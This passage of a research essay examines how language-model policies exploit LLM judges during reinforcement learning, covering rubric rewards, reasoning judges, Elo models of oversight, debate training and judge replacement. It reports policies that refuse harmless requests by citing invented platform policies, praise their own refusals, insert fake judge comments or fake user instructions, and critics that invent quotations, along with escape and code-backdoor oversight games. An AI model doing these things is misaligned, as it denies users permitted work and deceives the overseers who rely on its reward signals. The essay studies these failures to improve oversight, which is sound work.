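The panel's rubric-free instructions were to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer short, accurate answers to long ones with several errors, so judges with other instructions might have rated the trained policy more favorably.

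### Keeping the checker and changing what it checks

If the rubric is the problem, changing the reward should help even when the checker stays the same. Ryu, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) with a policy of the same size and a 35-billion-parameter checker. With the usual rubric reward, medical answers became almost four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy to the original model only 3.1% of the time.

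They then added a second measurement. The checker also went through the answer sentence by sentence and decided whether each sentence was accurate and contributed something the rubric needed. The share of sentences that passed both tests is the answer's precision, and the share of the rubric that the answer met, by weight, is its coverage. The new reward was the harmonic mean of the two:

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

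The policy trained on the usual reward averaged 35.7% coverage and 25.5% precision, while the one trained on the new reward averaged 32.5% and 53.2%. If these were the results for two single answers, the usual reward would give the first a higher score (0.36 to 0.33), and the new reward would give the second a higher score (0.40 to 0.30). GPT-5.4 preferred the policy trained on the new reward to the original model 68.0% of the time.

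Adding two criteria to every rubric, one for accuracy and one for leaving out anything unnecessary, raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 4.3%. The rubrics that Scale AI analysed had about 26 criteria each, so a policy could probably fail the two new ones with little effect on its score.

The win rates depend heavily on the instructions for the comparison. A policy that Ryu and colleagues trained with an alternative reward beat the original model 20.7% of the time under one set of instructions and 88.6% under another. They did not report results for the usual reward under the second set. The evidence that rubric training made answers longer and less precise is therefore firmer than any estimate of how much worse the answers became overall.

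### Judge error and specification error

A judge error is a wrong verdict on something the judge was told to check, such as crediting a recommendation that lacks its required reason. A more capable judge will usually make fewer of these errors. A specification error is a fault in what the judge is told to check, such as a rubric that ignores false statements. Even a judge that applies such a rubric perfectly can reward a bad answer.

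A more capable judge does not correct a specification error, because it would have to depart from its instructions to do so. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to assess only the supplied criteria and not to add implicit ones. This rule makes verdicts easier to predict and audit, but a judge that follows instructions more reliably will also more reliably ignore a serious flaw that the rubric does not mention. The reachability argument assumes that a capable judge will give a low score to an answer it recognises as bad, but a fixed rubric may require it to give a high one.

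A vague criterion can make the two kinds of error hard to tell apart. If the stent rubric had asked the policy to "consider" the patient's location, the remark about regional guidelines would arguably have met it. Fan and Yoon therefore revise the wording of criteria during training, using the policy's own answers to find ambiguities. Clearer wording can turn an arguable verdict into one that a strong judge is likely to get right.

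Some specification errors begin to matter only after the policy has improved. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces overoptimization to rewards that do not distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. A rubric that gives full marks to both may work well early in training, when few answers are that good, but stop being useful later.

### Judges that reason before scoring

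A judge without a rubric can consider anything it notices. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied such judges on general instructions and examined whether reasoning in writing before giving a score helps.

Their design resembles the 2022 experiments on reward model size.

1. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, the model that had served as the strong checker in the rubric study. It scored answers from 0 to 9 after extended reasoning.
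2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores from about 164,000 examples. Some, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave only a score. Others, with up to 8 billion, learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well, followed by a round of reinforcement learning.
3. Three policies with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters trained against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

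The judges that did not reason failed in the familiar way, with their own scores climbing towards 9 while the gold judge's scores eventually collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline, as in 2022, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the decline. Adding a KL penalty to that judge's setup did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried.

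With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers would not have predicted this difference, since the 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only a score agreed slightly more (87.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (85.9).

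When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the 8-billion-parameter policy, trained from Llama 3.1, had stopped doing what users asked, although the reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem when measured by the gold reward alone. The policy refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and claimed that a platform policy forbade them. It then wrote a line suggesting that the answer had ended, followed by a favourable assessment of its own refusal and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. All 100 answers the researchers inspected followed this strategy.

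The gold judge accepted the invented policy as real and gave high scores for what it took to be correct refusals. Its instructions already told it to treat answers crafted to win high scores as very poor, and markers showed where the answer began and ended. The researchers added rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still missed it. Because the instructions covered the case, this was an error in judging.

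Self-praise is also a known exploit in rubric-based training, as Wang and colleagues noted in their study of planted biases. Here the policy combined self-praise with fake rules that made the praise look justified.

In the rubric study, gpt-oss-120b held up well as a checker, but the runs lasted only about 475 steps. In this experiment, the rapid rise that came with the trick began only after 700 steps or more. The step counts are not directly comparable, because the number of answers per step and the type of reward differed, but a run that looks safe at step 475 may have ended before the policy found a way to exploit the judge.

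### Exploits that fooled judges outside training

The gold judge never scored an answer during policy training, although the smaller judges had learned from it. GPT-4.1 had no role in the experiment. It is a standard judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model.

On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 50% would mean equal quality. It ranked above Gemini 2.5, at 85.2%, and just below OpenAI's o3, at 92.4%. On a set of harder technical prompts with a different baseline, the policy scored 39.1%.

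A second Llama policy was trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts with a correction for style, and 99.2% and 97.2% without it. After answering, this policy wrote a false version of the user's request with extra formatting rules, then another answer that obeyed them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the extra rules as part of the user's request and penalized the other model for breaking them.

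Exploits did not always transfer this well. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy. In the rubric study, the panel rejected many of the credits that GPT-4o-mini gave. In Wang's runs, exploits transferred only partly from Qwen judges to a Llama judge. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both date from 2025, so the results do not show whether the same exploits would work on the strongest current models.

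The way a judge is trained may affect whether exploits that fool it also fool other judges. Liu and colleagues trained a second set of reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's written reasoning. At 4 billion parameters, this judge agreed with the gold judge almost as much as the one trained on that reasoning did (85.1 versus 85.9). Policies again won high scores from these judges, but not from the gold judge. The researchers conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes the smaller judge more effective. Given what the successful policies wrote, another explanation is that the smaller judge also learned the gold judge's blind spots, so a policy that learned to exploit the smaller judge could also exploit the gold judge.

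The gold score fell further with judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning before scoring than with those that wrote about 200, and neither group generally matched the judges that wrote about 980. More reasoning made a judge harder to fool with ordinary bad answers, but the policies trained against the most thorough judges learned the most effective tricks.

As in Zhou's mathematics experiments, a policy trained against a smaller judge learned to fool a larger one. Here, the larger judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy. This result rules out the strongest version of the out-of-reach step.

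A more modest version of the claim could still be true. An untrained policy would hardly ever refuse a harmless request, invent a rule against it and then praise the refusal. If the policy had trained against gpt-oss-120b from the start, it might have produced such responses too rarely for training to reinforce them. Liu and colleagues did not test this. Training against the smaller judge may have led the policy to an exploit it would not have found against the larger one, just as training against weaker versions of KataGo helped the Go adversary find its exploit.

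A policy's propensity to use a trick therefore depends on its training history. If a developer trains with a weaker judge first and the policy uses a trick in every answer by the time a stronger judge is introduced, its propensity is close to 1, and only the new judge's false-positive rate for that trick limits exposure. The stronger judge may then be unsafe for this policy even if it would have been safe for a fresh one.

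## A fixed judge and an improving policy

Successful training makes the policy more capable, so a judge with fixed weights loses part of its lead. A judge that starts far ahead of the policy may end training only slightly ahead, or behind. How long the judge's lead protects against exploitation depends on how fast the policy catches up and whether developers can retrain or replace the judge in time.

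### Creative writing with four sizes of policy

Raychev and colleagues varied the size of both the judge and the policy on short-story writing, a task without right answers. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion.

1. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had more votes. It was right about 79% of new pairs.
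2. The gold judge labelled other pairs, and the smaller judges learned to predict its labels. Some gave only a verdict, while others first reasoned in writing.
3. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts and the judge picked the better one. Direct preference optimization then favoured the winners. The pairs were new at every step, so the policy could adapt to the judge.
4. Every ten steps, up to about step 460, the researchers had the gold judge compare the policy's stories with those from other stages of training. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, on which a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons.

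When judges gave only a verdict, the policy's peak rating kept rising as the judge grew larger than the policy. A policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at a rating of 1,488 under a judge of its own size, 1,549 under an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 under a 14-billion-parameter judge. The benefit was less regular with reasoning judges, where the peak was slightly higher under the 8-billion-parameter judge (1,507) than under the 14-billion-parameter one (1,451).

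The researchers then kept a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters and changed the policy.

| Policy's parameters | Judge's parameters ÷ policy's | Step at which the gold rating peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 6.7 | near the end |
| 1.7 billion | 2.4 | near the end |
| 4 billion | 1 | about 320 |
| 8 billion | 0.5 | about 130 |

This is the order the gap account predicts. The decline was also large. Between steps 320 and 460, the training judge's rating of the 4-billion-parameter policy rose by 163 points while the gold judge's rating fell by 301. In a direct comparison of the two versions, the training judge would have preferred the later one about 72% of the time, and the gold judge would have preferred the earlier one about 85%.

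The largest policy still had the highest peak of the four, at step 130. But a developer who chose when to stop based on experience with the smaller policies would have trained it for far too long.

Larger policies kept improving under the judges that gave only a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450 under a 4-billion-parameter judge of this kind, but at step 130 under the reasoning judge of the same size. The gap in parameters between policy and judge was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference. The runs ended soon after step 450, so a later decline is possible.

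The table is modest evidence for the gap account. Each row comes from a single run, and a larger policy may reach the limit of what it can learn from the judge sooner simply because it learns faster, without being any better at finding the judge's errors. The 2022 finding was that policy size hardly changed the KL distance at which the peak occurred. Raychev and colleagues could not reliably reconstruct KL distance for their runs, so the two results do not directly conflict.

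### Quality as another model's opinion

All of these ratings come from one model trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. Its 79% accuracy on such stories doesn't show how well it judges stories from a policy that has trained for hundreds of steps. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues also used a larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare some of the stories from the best policies trained with verdict-only judges against those from the best policies trained with reasoning judges. The gold ratings implied that the verdict-only policies should win about 69% of comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 82% when they had 14 billion. Under the larger model, the verdict-only policies won 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%), respectively.

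The choice of gold judge may determine which kind of training judge appears to work better. In Raychev and colleagues' study of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. Liu and colleagues had found that policies trained against reasoning judges did better. Their gold judge reasoned before scoring, whereas Raychev and colleagues' gave only a verdict. In both studies, the kind of training judge that worked better was the one that resembled the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues say that shared preferences may account for part of the advantage they measured, but they did not test this.

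### What a lead in Elo is worth

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled oversight as a contest between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Each model has one rating as a guard and another as an opponent. Engels and colleagues related both ratings to the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of competing chatbots. They assumed that skill at a contest stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once the model can't get any better at the contest.

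They tested this in four games with up to 14 models:

- In Mafia, a group of players tries to identify a secret saboteur. Both sides improved with general ability, the guards faster.
- In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters who argue for opposite answers. More capable models were better judges, but they were no better at winning over a judge.
- In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a malfunction in a program and the guard inspects the code. Opponents improved steeply and guards hardly at all. More capable opponents did not hide their malfunctions better, but they more often wrote one that worked.
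- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company in a role-played scenario. Guards improved and opponents did not.

The slopes matter because the judge and the policy may both improve from one generation of models to the next. Suppose that 100 points of general ability add 50 points to a model's skill as a guard and 100 to its skill as an opponent. If a developer upgrades both models by 100 points per generation, the judge keeps the same lead in general ability, but its lead in skill at the game shrinks by 50 points each generation. In a game like Debate, the same upgrades would increase the judge's lead in skill.

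Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight succeeds when the trusted guard's general rating is 400 points below that of the model it oversees. Even with the best number of intermediate steps, the estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The estimate for Debate was 51.7%, but a judge that guesses would succeed 50% of the time. These figures are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the tested models were at most 274 points apart.

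Engels and colleagues do not model guards with a higher general rating than their opponents, because they consider oversight unnecessary in that case. This assumes roughly what the out-of-reach step is supposed to establish. The 72-billion-parameter judge that accepted empty answers from a much smaller policy is a counterexample, at least if the judge's lead is measured in parameters.

### Why training is harsher than the averages

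The formula still gives a rough idea of how a lead shrinks. In this example, the policy submits a bad answer and the judge wins by rejecting it. The judge starts 400 points ahead and its rating stays fixed, while the policy gains 100 points each training round. The last column assumes that the policy submits eight bad answers to one problem and that the judge's verdicts on them are independent.

| Rounds completed | Judge's lead in Elo | Bad answers rejected | Chance that at least one of eight gets through |
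|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 91% | 53% |
| 1 | 300 | 85% | 73% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 89% |
| 3 | 100 | 64% | 97% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 99.6% |

Even a judge that rejects 91% of bad answers still accepts at least one in more than half of the groups sampled on problems the policy cannot solve. GRPO reinforces an answer most strongly when it is the only one in its group that the judge accepts.

The effect of further training depends on whether the bad answers the judge accepts have something in common. Suppose the policy writes a certain pattern in 9% of its bad answers, and the judge always accepts those and rejects all other bad answers. The average rejection rate is still 91%. But training makes the pattern more common, and once every bad answer contains it, the judge rejects none of them. This can happen without any gain in the policy's general ability, because it depends on how often the policy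 produces the pattern, which an average over all contests hides.

Engels and colleagues prompted the opponents in the four games to deceive, and did not train them against their guards. They say training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they could not do this with the many commercial models in their study.

Honest improvement has the opposite effect, because a better policy writes fewer bad answers. If the share of bad answers falls from 60% to 20% over the four rounds while the judge's false-positive rate rises from 9% to 50%, accepted bad answers rise only from about 5% to 10% of all the policy's answers. The judge has lost its entire lead over the policy, but most of the answers it accepts are still good.

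### A policy that overtakes its judge

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and an early version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash as the policy. The judge could solve about 67% of the competition mathematics problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution without seeing a reference answer, and the reward was the share that were favourable.

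In plain training, true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert fake comments from the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by the time it was 60% complete. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed.

The judge's weights never changed, but it checked less as the run went on. Its written response shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it began repeating the policy's steps and accepting unsupported claims. So a judge can work less carefully later in a run than its skill at the start suggests, and testing a fixed judge on fixed answers would miss this.

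The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited it faster. This result fits the gap account and the judge account equally well, because the change both made the judge worse and widened the gap.

Debate training added a critique, written by the same model that wrote the solution, and the judge read both before deciding. If the solution received a reward of r, the critique received 1 − r, so the critic gained from exposing a mistake that the judge would otherwise have missed.

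| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 percentage points of the 4.7-point gap between the other two methods. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more useful than the gain because a developer without reference answers has no direct way to tell when the peak has passed.

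Debate may have worked here because the critic shares the policy's weights and so improves along with it. In preliminary experiments, the researchers used a critic that did not train, and the results were similar to or worse than those of plain training. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the policy. For the weakened judge, they also let the policy reply to the critique, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critique alone.

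However, the critic exploited the judge too. Without a length limit, it wrote long critiques that won almost every time. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters, and with the weakened judge it often invented quotations from the solution. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because it received no reward for it.

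The post also states a version of the existence argument. It hypothesizes that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something in the training process prevents it. The experiments are consistent with this, since every policy trained against a judge alone learned to exploit that judge. But none of those judges was far more capable than its policy, even at the start, so the experiments do not test the case that matters most to the reachability argument.

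### Judges trained on older models' answers

A judge can also fall behind when no policy has trained against it. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on answers from one generation of models and tested them on answers from the next.

The study used competition mathematics problems with known answers. Four older or smaller models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and five mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. The researchers fine-tuned three judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, using each of three training methods.

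All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This could be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But eight of nine new judges trained on the stronger models' answers did worse on the weaker models' answers, so unfamiliarity with the answers must also account for some of the loss.

The losses are small compared with the effects of training a policy directly against a judge. Singh and colleagues measured only one problem, which is that a policy's answers move away from the judge's training data as the policy improves. Reinforcement learning adds a second, because it also pushes the answers toward whatever the judge rewards. Wang's general-purpose judges, which had no such fine-tuning, showed the first problem too.

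Losses were even larger on questions absent from the judges' training data, where nearly all the judges did worse, by up to 10.2 points. As policies improve, developers tend to give them harder problems, so a judge may have to assess unfamiliar answers to unfamiliar questions.

### Renewing the judge

The obvious response is to update the judge as the policy improves. In the study by Singh and colleagues, judges trained on the stronger models' answers beat those trained on the weaker models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points at grading strong answers, and lost at most 3.3 points on the weaker models' answers. Further training an existing judge took less compute than training a new one and worked almost as well for two of the three judges. For the third, training from scratch was 3.3 points better.

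Such updates need correct labels for the new answers. Singh and colleagues had reference solutions, but a developer who has those for every training problem has little need for a judge. For essays or research plans, the labels must come from people or another model, and labelling becomes harder as the answers improve.

It is also hard to know when to replace the judge. In the creative-writing runs, replacing it at step 300 would have been just before the 4-billion-parameter policy's peak but 170 steps after the 8-billion-parameter policy's peak. Replacing the judge too late can leave a policy that rarely writes anything except what the old judge rewarded. The 2022 formula for repeated retraining does not account for this.

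The most accurate new judge is also not always the best one for training. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training, then used each version to train a policy. A version with 79.2% accuracy on fixed test pairs produced a better-rated policy than a later version with 82.3%.

Developers can use a chain of judges instead of retraining one. A trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues worked out when this helps by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step, since every step has to succeed.

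Suppose the target model is 800 points above the first trusted model in general ability, and that general ability adds equally to skill as a guard and as an opponent. The developer can try to cover the distance in one step or in four steps of 200 points.

| When guard and opponent have equal general ability | One step of 800 points | Each step of 200 points | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are evenly matched | 1% | 24% | 0.3% |
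| The guard is 800 points ahead at the contest | 50% | 97% | 88% |

A chain helps a great deal in the second case and makes things worse in the first, so renewing the judge in small steps is promising only where catching bad answers is much easier than getting them accepted. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a model trained by a flawed judge may carry the flaw forward when it becomes the next judge.

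### The strongest policy has no far stronger judge

For a small policy, a developer can usually find a much more capable judge, and can switch to a better one when the policy improves. A laboratory training its most capable model can't do this, because any judge with a large lead in general ability would itself be the laboratory's most capable model. Kenton and colleagues expect current models to supply the reward for training the next generation. If so, the judge will at best match the policy, and will fall behind it by the end of a successful run.

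The reachability argument therefore doesn't apply to the models whose errors would matter most, at least if "stronger" means more capable overall. A judge may still have other advantages, such as seeing a reference answer, solving the problem first, using more computation on each verdict or reading a critique. These don't require a larger model, but they work only on some tasks, and they failed in several of the earlier experiments.

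The strongest model could also become its own judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained their critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, using the true answers as feedback, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. Training a capable model to judge may therefore be easier than training it to persuade a weaker judge, but only when true answers are available for the training.

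General ability is an unreliable guide to judging ability. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals, a task with no answer key. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers scored confidently and at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

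In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agentic work. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of 50%.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models. The test also uses human preference as its standard, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had made a serious effort, since the researchers had spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 had used little reasoning and no web search.

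Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A policy trained on these verdicts could learn to restate the question persuasively without proposing a better idea, and a generally more capable judge might not detect this.
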